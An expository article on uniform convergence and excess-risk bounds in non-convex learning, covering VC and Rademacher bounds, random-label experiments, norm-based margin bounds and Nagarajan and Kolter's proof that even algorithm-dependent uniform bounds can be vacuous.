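# Uniform convergence and excess-risk bounds in non-convex learning

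## What do uniform convergence and excess-risk bounds promise?

Statistical learning theory studies when a model that fits a limited sample of data will also do well on new data from the same source. Its central results are bounds, which are inequalities that hold with high probability over the random draw of the sample. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training performance and true performance for every model in a class at once. An excess-risk bound limits how much worse the trained model is than the best model in that class.

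Both ideas go back to the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. According to *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015), they worked out in 1971 when the observed frequencies of all events in a family converge uniformly to their probabilities. In 1991 they linked this kind of convergence to the success of the simplest training rule, which picks the model with the lowest training loss.

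### Risk, training loss and two ways to fall short

In the standard setting, a learner has n examples drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "dog". A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, with higher numbers for worse predictions. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is an error rate. The squared loss, common in regression, is the squared difference between the predicted and true values. The simplest bounds assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1.

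The learner chooses from a hypothesis class H, which might be all straight lines, all decision trees up to some depth, or all the functions that one neural network architecture can compute as its weights vary. For a model h in H, the population risk R(h) is the expected loss on a fresh example. The empirical risk R_n(h) is the average loss on the n training examples. The learner cannot compute R(h) because the distribution is unknown, so the natural rule is to minimize R_n(h) instead. A model with the lowest empirical risk in H is an empirical risk minimizer, or ERM.

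A model with low empirical risk can still have a very high error on new data. In the course notes *Statistical Learning Theory*, Sutherland (2024) fits polynomials of rising degree to a small set of points scattered around a cubic curve. A constant function has a mean squared error of 1.85 on the training points and 1.16 on test points. The cubic fit lowers these to 0.23 and 0.34. At degree 9 the training error falls to 0.07 but the test error rises to 3.08, and at degree 14 the training error is 0.00 and the test error is 778,473.

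A model's generalization gap is R(h) − R_n(h), its population risk minus its training risk. Its excess risk is R(h) − R(h*), where h* is the model in H with the lowest population risk. One can be small while the other is large. Suppose the best classifier in H errs on 10% of new cases. A model that errs on 40% of its training examples and 41% of new cases has a gap of only 0.01 and an excess risk of 0.31. A model that fits its training set perfectly but errs on 12% of new cases has a gap of 0.12 and an excess risk of 0.02, and most users would much prefer it.

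The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) calls the gap the "generalization error", a name others give to the population risk. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021), a survey of the theory, measures excess risk against the best of all possible functions and calls the shortfall against h* the estimation error. The two comparisons differ by the approximation error, which is the population risk of h* minus the lowest risk any function could reach. This error depends on the class and the distribution, and more data does not reduce it. For example, a learner restricted to straight lines cannot match a cubic curve, however many points it has.

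### Why a chosen model is harder than a fixed one

Take a single model h and fix it before looking at any data. Its losses on the n examples are then independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean R(h), and R_n(h) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

P( |R_n(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), ε is about 0.0136. The same calculation justifies held-out test sets. If a model had no contact with 10,000 test examples, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of its test error.

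Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the trained model because, as Sutherland explains, the choice of model depended on all of the examples, so its losses on them are no longer independent. For example, if 1,000 models label ten examples by independent fair coin flips, each has a population risk of exactly 0.5 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. But the chance that at least one model gets all ten right is about 62%, so a learner who picks the model with the fewest errors will usually get one with zero training error and a population risk of 0.5. The inequality still holds for each individual model, but the learner has selected the one for which the sample was most misleading.

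Pointwise and uniform convergence differ in where "for all models" appears in the statement. Kandasamy's lecture slides, *Statistical Learning Theory*, define both. Pointwise convergence means that for every h in H, |R_n(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The samples for which this inequality fails may differ from one model to the next. Uniform convergence means that with probability at least 1 − δ, |R_n(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε holds for every h in H simultaneously. All failures then fall within a single set of samples that has probability at most δ, and outside that set the inequality holds for whichever model the learner chooses, regardless of how it chooses.

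For a finite class, the step from pointwise to uniform takes one line. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). There are |H| models, and Hoeffding's inequality covers each of them, so

P( some h in H has |R_n(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

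|R_n(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε, where ε = √( log(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 models, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is log(40,000) ≈ 10.6 and ε is about 0.023. Covering a thousand models instead of one raises ε by less than a percentage point. The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so a million models would raise ε to no more than 0.030. ε shrinks slowly as the sample grows, since halving it takes four times the data.

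### From a small gap to a small excess risk

A bound on the gap is not yet a bound on the excess risk. To connect them, add and subtract the empirical risks of h and h*:

R(h) − R(h*) = [R(h) − R_n(h)] + [R_n(h) − R_n(h*)] + [R_n(h*) − R(h*)].

This identity holds for any model h. The bracket R(h) − R_n(h) is the generalization gap of the trained model, and it is hard to bound because h depends on the data. The bracket R_n(h*) − R(h*) can be bounded with Hoeffding's inequality for a single model, because h* is determined by the distribution and does not depend on the sample, even though the learner does not know which model it is. The remaining bracket, R_n(h) − R_n(h*), compares the training losses of the two models. If h is an ERM, this bracket cannot be positive, since no model in the class has a lower training loss than h.

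The classical theorem follows. If uniform convergence holds within ε, the two outer brackets are each at most ε, so the ERM has an excess risk of at most 2ε. In the example with 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, 2ε is about 0.046, so with 95% confidence the model with the fewest training errors is within 4.6 percentage points of the best of the thousand. Sutherland gets a slightly smaller figure because the proof only has to rule out any model's training error being far below its true error, and h*'s being far above. That leaves |H| + 1 one-sided events instead of 2|H|, and the excess-risk bound becomes √(2 log((|H|+1)/δ)/n), which is 0.0445 here.

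What about a model that is not an ERM? Its optimization error is R_n(h) minus the lowest training loss in the class. The middle bracket can be no larger than this, because R_n(h*) is itself at least the lowest training loss. So any model whatever satisfies

excess risk ≤ 2ε + optimization error.

A model in the running example whose training error is 5 points above the minimum has an excess risk of at most 9.6 points. The bound has to include the optimization error, because the excess risk also has a lower bound that grows with it. Let ĥ be an ERM. Uniform convergence gives R(h) ≥ R_n(h) − ε and R(h*) ≤ R(ĥ) ≤ R_n(ĥ) + ε, and subtracting shows that the excess risk is at least the optimization error minus 2ε. When ε is small, almost all of the optimization error therefore carries over to new data. The model in the example is at least 0.4 points worse than the best in its class, and one that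 missed the minimum by 20 points is at least 15 points worse.

Bottou and Bousquet made this third source of error part of the general theory in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. They argue that small problems involve the usual tradeoff between approximation error and estimation error, while in large problems the tradeoff also includes the amount of computation the optimization algorithm needs. Kandasamy defines "optimization error" differently, as the difference in population risk between the model that the algorithm returns and the true ERM, which nobody can observe. The training-loss version is at least partly observable because R_n(h) is known, although the minimum it should be compared with often is not.

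### Infinite classes and vacuous bounds

The union bound breaks down when H is infinite, and even the lines in a plane form an infinite class. The usual replacement for log |H| is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can fit random noise. Attach to each of the n examples a random sign σ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then look for the model whose losses line up best with those signs, and average the result over signs and samples:

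Rad_n(H) = E sup_h (1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ(h, z_i),

where ℓ(h, z_i) is the loss of h on example i and "sup" means the largest value over the class. The link to uniform convergence runs through a device called symmetrization. Replace R(h) by the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of n examples. Since each real example and its imaginary twin have the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing on average, so one may multiply their difference in loss by a random sign. Splitting the two samples apart again costs a factor of two, and the expected value of the largest gap in the class is therefore at most 2 Rad_n(H). Changing any one training example moves that largest gap by at most 1/n, which keeps it close to its average. The result, in Kandasamy's form, is that with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

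|R_n(h) − R(h)| ≤ 2 Rad_n(H) + √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Bartlett and colleagues also show that the expected largest deviation is at least half the Rademacher complexity (defined with absolute values) minus a term of order 1/√n. For bounded losses, a complexity that shrinks to zero is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for uniform convergence. The Rademacher bound is more general than the union bound but has larger constants. For the class of 1,000 models, the standard estimate of Rad_n(H) is 0.037, which gives a gap of 0.088, almost four times the figure from the union bound.

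For classifiers with two labels, a simpler measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Straight lines in the plane can separate three well-placed points in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. With a VC dimension of v, the Rademacher complexity is at most √(2v log(en/v)/n), where e is the base of natural logarithms. For lines in the plane and n = 10,000, the guaranteed gap is about 0.16, which is small enough to be useful even though the class is infinite. Bartlett and colleagues report that no training rule can beat this kind of rate in general, because for every method that picks a model from the class, some distribution forces an excess risk of order √(v/n). Faster rates need further assumptions about the class, the loss or the distribution.

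The other extreme is a class so rich that it can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on any sample. For any choice of signs, some model errs on exactly the examples with a plus sign, so Rad_n(H) is 1/2 and the bound on the gap exceeds 1. This bound is true but vacuous, meaning that it is no smaller than the limit we already knew, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Finite classes can produce vacuous bounds too. Sutherland points out that every model on a computer belongs to a finite class because it occupies a finite number of bits. A 100-megabyte network is one of at most 2 to the power 800 million, and the logarithm of that number is about 555 million. To guarantee with just 50% confidence that the ERM comes within 20 percentage points of the best such network, the finite-class bound requires about 28 billion examples. With 10,000 examples, it puts the gap below 167, which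 is vacuous because the gap can't exceed 1. The bound is this loose partly because the union bound treats two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one weight as if their errors were unrelated. Rademacher complexity can take such overlap into account, but whether that is enough for large networks is a separate question.

Rich classes also make interpolation possible, that is, fitting the training data with zero error. Since the loss is never negative, a model with zero training loss is an ERM for that loss, and its optimization error is zero. (Zero classification error does not imply that a network also minimizes the logistic loss it may have been trained on.) With zero training loss, the generalization gap equals the population risk, so the usefulness of the bound depends entirely on how small ε is.

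### Two meanings of "non-convex"

No step so far has used convexity. The word has two senses in this subject, and they are easy to confuse because both apply to neural networks.

A training objective is convex in the weights if, along the straight segment between any two settings of the weights, the loss never rises above the line joining its values at the endpoints. Every local minimum of such an objective is a global one. A class of functions H is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Whether H is convex does not depend on how its functions are parameterized.

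A function class can be convex even when the training objective is not. Consider a linear function written with two weights in place of one, h(x) = u·v·x, and trained with squared loss. The functions of this form are all the straight lines through the origin, and the average of two such lines is another, so the class is convex. The settings u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 both give slope 1, but their midpoint, u = v = 0, gives slope 0. If slope 1 fits the data perfectly, the loss is zero at both settings and positive at the midpoint, so the objective is not convex in the weights. The class of 1,000 distinct models is not convex, since the average of two of its members is generally not a member, but finding its ERM only requires comparing 1,000 empirical risks.

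Petersen and colleagues prove that the functions computable by a fixed network architecture do not form a convex set, except possibly when the activation function (the nonlinearity inside each unit) is a polynomial, which in practice it is not. For common activations, the set remains non-convex even after one adds every function within any fixed distance of it. They stress that this is different from the loss being non-convex in the weights. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) draws the same distinction and adds that one can make any class convex by including all weighted averages of its members, which leaves the original parameterization no less awkward.

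The uniform bound remains valid when the objective or the class is non-convex. A non-convex objective can increase the middle bracket of the decomposition, because training may stop short of the minimum. A non-convex class affects how fast the excess risk can shrink. Van Erven and colleagues note that with squared loss and a convex class of moderate size, the excess risk of an ERM falls like 1/n, but without convexity ERM does not achieve this rate for all distributions.

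### What each guarantee covers

A uniform bound doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so it applies equally to an exact minimizer, a network trained with early stopping, and a model picked by hand. This makes it attractive for non-convex training, where nobody can be sure which model the algorithm will return. But the bound also applies to useless models. If one photograph in ten shows a cat, a classifier that always answers "cat" is wrong on about 90% of both the training set and new photographs, so its generalization gap is close to zero.

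Even a small class can underfit, meaning that its training error is high. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, observe that uniform convergence rules out substantial overfitting but not underfitting. They consider functions on the integers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. One class contains the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and another contains the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The finite-class bound depends on a class only through its size, so it is the same for both. If the true rule is f(x) = x, the first class contains it, but the second fits most samples of three or more points badly.

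The excess-risk theorem does address quality, but only relative to the best model in the class. The best member of the second class would have zero excess risk and still be a poor model, because excess risk does not include approximation error. The more serious restriction is that the theorem assumes the trained model is a global minimizer of the training loss. Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018) point out in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization* that with a non-convex loss, one typically cannot even verify that a model is a global minimizer, and that finding one can be computationally intractable in the worst case.

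Suppose training on a class with ε = 0.023 ends at a training error of 30%. The uniform bound puts the true error between about 28% and 32%, but it holds whether or not the class contains a better model. If the class contains nothing better, the optimization error is zero and the excess risk is at most 0.046. If the search got stuck while a nearly perfect model existed elsewhere in the class, the excess risk is close to 0.3.

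## Why are bounds over the whole hypothesis class vacuous for large networks?

Take a network with one million parameters, store each parameter as a 32-bit number, and train it on 60,000 examples, the size of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The class has at most 2 to the power 32 million models, and the logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million, so the finite-class bound is

ε = √(22,200,000 / 120,000) ≈ 13.6.

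This bound is vacuous, and cutting each parameter to a single bit would only lower ε to 2.4. With 32-bit parameters, ε drops below 1 at about 11 million examples and reaches 0.1 at about 1.1 billion.

By the same formula, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with 60,000 examples and 95% confidence requires a class small enough that about 1,700 bits can identify any model in it. A network with 32-bit parameters reaches that limit at about 54 parameters, which is why compression bounds rely on much shorter descriptions of trained networks.

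### Counting labellings instead of weights

Counting weight settings exaggerates the size of a class, because many settings produce the same predictions. The VC dimension depends only on the labellings that the class can produce. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked out how large it gets for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x) and are the most common choice. Let v be the largest VC dimension of any such network with d parameters and L layers. Then

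c · dL log(d/L) ≤ v ≤ C · dL log d,

where c and C are fixed constants. A deep network can therefore have a VC dimension many times its number of parameters.

The lower bound comes from a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. Each input specifies a weight and a digit position. The first layer selects the weight, and the remaining layers extract the digit, which is the label. One weight can hold the labels of many inputs, and a deeper network can read out more of them. With ten digits per weight, an eight-layer network with one million parameters has a VC dimension of at least 9.7 million, so counting labellings gives no better bound for this network than counting the bits in its weights. The classical bound scales as √(v/n), where v is the VC dimension and n is the sample size, and is about 13 here before constants and logarithms.

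This network is artificial, though, and a large VC dimension only means that every labelling is possible on some large set of inputs. A standard network might be unable to fit arbitrary labels on 50,000 real photographs, or training might never find weights that fit them. A bound based on the actual data could then be much smaller.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested both possibilities. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained standard networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time, and kept all the training settings they had used for the true labels. Because the random labels are unrelated to the images, no model can do better than about 10%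 accuracy on new data.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.00% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.00% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

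Using random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. Networks also reached zero training error when the images were random noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

These runs used no explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. On ImageNet, the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels when trained with a weight penalty and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), so this regularization did not shrink the class enough to make the bounds informative. AlexNet on CIFAR-10 was an exception, failing to converge on random labels when trained with a weight penalty. Regularization helps these networks generalize but is not the main reason they do. With the true ImageNet labels, turning off all regularization lowered test accuracy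 from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the models that training can reach do not form a simple class. If they did, the generalization gap would be small. Random labels force the true error to be high, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero.

### From random labels to Rademacher complexity

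Rademacher complexity measures almost the same thing as this experiment. With the zero-one loss, a model matches the random signs perfectly if it misclassifies every example with a plus sign and no others. We can search for such a model by giving every example with a plus sign a wrong label, leaving the other labels unchanged, and training a network on the result.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They gave each image a random class with probability p, for values of p between 0 and 1, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every p, including p ≈ 0.56, where half of the labels are wrong. Flipping one sign changes the best match by at most 2/n, so with 50,000 images the best match for a single draw of signs is within about 0.012 of the average with 95% confidence. One successful run is therefore strong evidence that the Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum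 of 1/2, which makes the bound on the gap vacuous.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + p weights, where p is now the number of values in each input, can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, places one unit's threshold just below each projected point, and solves a triangular system of equations for the output weights. For their version of CIFAR-10, with 2,352 values per image, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table. But it requires 50,000 hidden units, so the evidence for networks of ordinary width is still experimental.

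A better proof could not make the uniform bound small. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin's lower bound implies that when the Rademacher complexity is near 1/2, the expected largest gap in the class is at least about 0.25. The Inception network trained on true labels had a gap of about 0.14, so even the best possible uniform bound over its whole class would overstate that gap.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, concludes from the experiment only that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak to be informative. The experiment doesn't show that large networks generalize badly, and it provides little information about excess risk. When the labels are completely random, every classifier errs on 90% of new images, so a network that has memorized its training set has a generalization gap of 0.9 and an excess risk of zero.

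The same Inception architecture had a generalization gap of 0.14 on true labels and 0.90 on random ones. Any quantity that depends only on the architecture is identical in the two cases, so a bound that explains the difference must vary between networks in the class.

### Bounds based on norms and margins

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, note that how well a linear classifier generalizes depends on its norm (the overall size of its weights) and its margin, not on how many weights it has. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network gets its training examples right by a wide margin and its output changes slowly as its weights change, small changes in the weights leave its answers the same. A bound based on counting networks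 can then count two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one weight as one.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned this idea into a theorem for deep networks. Let A_1, …, A_L be the weight matrices. The spectral norm ‖A_i‖ is the largest factor by which A_i can stretch a vector, and for a ReLU network the product of these norms limits how fast the output can change with the input. With high probability, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

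error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( B·S / (γ√n) ),

S = ( Π ‖A_i‖ ) · ( Σ ( ‖A_i − M_i‖₂,₁ / ‖A_i‖ )^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Here B is the typical length of an input vector, and Õ hides constants, logarithms and a small term for the failure probability. The M_i are reference matrices fixed before training, such as zero or the initial weights. For each layer, the (2,1) norm sums the distance of each unit's incoming weights from their reference values. The number of parameters appears only through a logarithm of the width.

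The proof replaces the infinite class with a finite list of representative networks. For each layer, it builds a list of matrices that approximates every allowed matrix on the training data. Later layers can magnify an approximation error by at most the product of their spectral norms, which is why S contains a product. The logarithm of the combined list's length then gives a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

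Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky also found experimental support when they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. Unlike a parameter count, the product of spectral norms was sensitive to the data. It rose and fell with the generalization gap (which they call "excess risk") and was larger for random labels. It kept growing during training after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth.

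*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains that a bound that divides by the margin also needs the product of norms to stay valid when the weights are rescaled. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so scaling up those weights could make a bound based on raw margins arbitrarily small for any network that fits its training data.

That product can make the bound very large. If each of five matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of 3, the product is 243, and with zero reference matrices the other factor in S is at least 5^(3/2), or about 11. With 60,000 examples, reducing the second term of the bound to 0.1 would require margins more than 100 times the typical input length, even ignoring the hidden constants.

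Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved a similar bound more simply, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) in place of the (2,1) norm. They also compared it with the VC bound. Even if the product of spectral norms, the input length and the margin cancel out exactly, their bound is smaller only when the Frobenius norm of each matrix is much less than √(width/depth) times its spectral norm. This requires matrices that stretch inputs mostly in a few directions.

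Earlier norm-based bounds also eventually rise with width, even when test error falls. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained two-layer networks with 64 to 32,768 hidden units. On CIFAR-10, 128 units were enough for zero training error, yet much wider networks had lower test error. Much of the weight norm in a wide network comes from its random starting values, and the hidden layer moves less far from those values as width increases. A bound based on that distance for each unit was the only one in their comparison that fell with width. It had the form √(C/n), where n is the number of training examples, and was still vacuous because C was much larger than n.

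### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound that is far too large might still be useful if it shrank at the same rate as the true error. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether the two norm-based bounds for deep networks shrink at that rate. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using SGD with a batch size of 1. They stopped each run once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that the margin in the bounds was the same at every sample size.

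Test error fell as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples, while both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times the data, test error would fall to 37% of its earlier value, while the bounds would grow by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds grow because the weights move further from initialization when there are more examples to fit. This distance grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, which more than cancels the √n in the denominator. The older bounds based on parameter count, by contrast, fall as 1/√n.

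A different choice of margin doesn't fix this. With γ set to the median training margin, the bounds still grew as n^0.48. Half of the training examples also count as errors at that margin, so the total can never fall below 0.5. The bounds grew faster, as n^0.94, for networks of width 128. In a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds fell at best as n^−0.066, while test error fell as n^−0.35.

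Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that the behavior of the bounds depends heavily on batch size. With 32 examples per update, the bounds fell as n^−0.23, while the test error fell as n^−0.44. At those rates, halving the test error takes about five times as much data, and halving the bound takes about twenty times as much. With n fixed at 16,384, larger batches lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude while test error rose slightly, so ranking batch sizes by their bounds gives the wrong order. The bounds therefore grow with n only in certain training settings, but they did not fall as fast as the test error in any of the settings Nagarajan and Kolter report.

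### Initialization-dependent bounds for shallow networks

Later work has made the norm-based approach much tighter for networks with one hidden layer. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, weight each hidden unit's movement by its influence on the output. For a network with one output, their main quantity is the path norm

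κ = Σ_j |v_j| · ‖w_j − w_j(0)‖,

where w_j is the vector of weights into unit j, w_j(0) is its starting value, and v_j is the weight from unit j to the output. Earlier bounds multiplied the total movement of the hidden layer by the total size of the output layer. If only one of N units moves and every output weight is 1/√N, κ is smaller than that product by a factor of √N. The proof sorts units into bands by how far they have moved, with each band reaching twice as far as the one before. Few bands are needed, so the bound depends on the width only through a logarithm, apart from a term for the network's initial outputs.

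Lei and Xie tested the bound on two tasks: distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 images, and airplanes from automobiles, with 10,000. Their widest network for the digits had 262,144 hidden units, or about 270 million weights, and they report bounds below 1 for highly overparameterized networks. A norm-based bound over a class of networks can therefore be non-vacuous. But these are easy two-class tasks, on which random guessing has an error rate of only 0.5. The networks were also trained lightly, in batches of 256, stopping once training error fell below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes through the data. Nagarajan and Kolter's results suggest that large batches favour this kind of bound.

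### Bounds over sets that depend on the data

Another approach gives up on a fixed class altogether. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, review bounds on the largest gap within a set W_S that depends on the sample S, typically the sequence of weights that training passes through. Most of these bounds have the form

largest gap in W_S ≲ √( (complexity of W_S + dependence of W_S on S + log(1/δ)) / n ).

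A bound over only the points on the training trajectory can have a much smaller complexity term than a bound over the full class. One version of this term sums powers of the edge lengths in the shortest tree connecting those points, so it is small when the trajectory stays in tight clusters.

The dependence term accounts for choosing the set W_S after seeing the data. Without it, one could let W_S contain only the final model, so that its complexity is zero, and the bound would wrongly imply a small gap for a network that had memorized random labels. Leroux and colleagues report that this term is essentially intractable for SGD and other common optimizers, so the full bound can't be evaluated in practice.

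(The survey also credits Nagarajan and Kolter with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning. Their theorem covers particular constructed examples, though in those it holds even for the set of models that training finds.)

In the survey's newest results, Tuci and colleagues replace the dependence term with a stability constant β, which measures how much the losses along the trajectory can change when one training example changes. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected largest gap is at most β^(1/3) times a factor that is always at least 4 and grows with the complexity of the trajectory. If β were as small as 1/n, the bound at n = 60,000 would be at least 0.10 even without the contribution from complexity, and it would shrink only as n^(−1/3). The size of β is an assumption about the training algorithm.

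## Does it help to count only the models that training actually finds?

A uniform convergence bound can be vacuous even when it covers only the models that training finds. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this for some problems where the trained model is nearly perfect. They excluded every model that the algorithm would not return on data of the kind at hand, which is as far as the restriction can go. There seems to be no reason for a bound to cover the excluded models, since training returns only a tiny fraction of the models that an architecture contains. For example, the class includes networks that memorize random labels, but training on real photographs does not find them.

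### The smallest set that a uniform bound can cover

Fix the data distribution, the sample size n, a failure probability δ and any randomness in the algorithm, such as the initial weights. Each possible training sample S then leads to one trained model, h_S. Choose a collection T of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, and call these the typical samples. Let H_T be the set of models that the algorithm returns on them. Writing R_S(h) for the average loss of h on the sample S, the bound for this choice of T is

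largest value of |R(h) − R_S(h)| over all h in H_T and all S in T.

The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest value that any choice of T can give.

No smaller set of models would work. If the set left out h_S for some typical sample S, and S turned out to be the training sample, the bound would not cover the trained model. Moving S into the excluded fraction δ just amounts to choosing a different T. The set also cannot contain only the model that training returned, because it has to be fixed in advance. Any bound over a fixed norm ball that contains the trained model with probability 1 − δ is therefore at least as large as the tightest one.

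### A linear classifier with 100,000 noise dimensions

Nagarajan and Kolter prove their theorem for a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part has a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of squared length 1/n. The noise part is independent of the label. Its D coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32.

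The classifier predicts the sign of h(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase y·h(x) on each example. This step adds y times each example's input to the weights. The signal weights w₁ become 2nu, and the noise weights w₂ become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

With n = 100 and D = 100,000, the signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4n‖u‖² = 4 to y·h(x) on a new example. The noise weights have a squared length of about 32 × 100 = 3,200, so their dot product with a fresh noise vector has variance 3,200 × 32/100,000 = 1.024 and a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier errs only when this dot product falls below −4, which happens about 4 times in 100,000.

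w₂ includes each training example's noise vector, which adds about 32 to the output on that example. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signals and labels, this term becomes −32 and the output is about 4 − 32 = −28.

| Data | Signal | Noise | y·h(x) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 | 0.00004 |
| Training sample | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 | 0 |
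| Training sample with noise negated | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 | 1 |

The classifier gets all 100 altered examples wrong. But a Gaussian with mean zero is symmetric, so the noise-negated sample S′ is exactly as likely to be drawn as S.

### From a mirrored sample to a vacuous bound

Let T be any collection of typical samples with δ = 0.05, so that a random sample S falls outside T with probability at most 0.05. Its mirror image S′ has the same distribution, so the same bound holds for S′. The probability that h_S has more than a tiny population risk, or gets any example in S′ right, is negligible. So at least about 90% of samples have the properties the argument needs: S and S′ are both in T, h_S has a population risk of about 0.00004, and h_S gets every example in S′ wrong.

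One such sample is enough to make the bound large. Since S is in T, the model h_S belongs to H_T. Since S′ is also in T, the bound must be at least as large as the difference between R(h_S) and the error of h_S on S′, or |0.00004 − 1|. Even the tightest bound is therefore at least 0.9999, while the true generalization gap is 0.00004.

The theorem covers any δ up to 1/4 and any target ε for the population risk. Once D exceeds a constant times the larger of n ln(n/δ) and n ln(1/ε), the generalization gap is at most ε and the tightest uniform bound is at least 1 − ε. Bounds that give each model its own value, such as norm-based bounds, are also nearly vacuous for most training samples.

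A bound for a single model could exclude that model's bad sample and stay almost as strong, but a uniform bound cannot do this because each model has a different bad sample.

A standard norm bound is no better here. It is proportional to the length of the weight vector (60) times the length of an input (5.7), divided by the margin (about 36) and √n (10), which comes to 0.94 before constants. It stays at that level as n grows because the length of the weight vector grows like √n. By the theorem, no more precise description of the weights would help, even one that fixes w₁ at its learned value and keeps only the most typical values of w₂.

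### Two spheres and a trained network

Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a network trained in the usual way, on a task without separate noise coordinates. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions. One class was spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLUs. They trained it with SGD, using a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 64, until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

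As the training set size n grew from 4,096 to 65,536, the test error fell like n^−0.5, to about a quarter of its starting value. To build the bad sample, Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point straight outward or inward onto the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original because both classes are uniform over their spheres. The network misclassified every point in the new sample, even with about 60,000 points, although it was not trained to do so.

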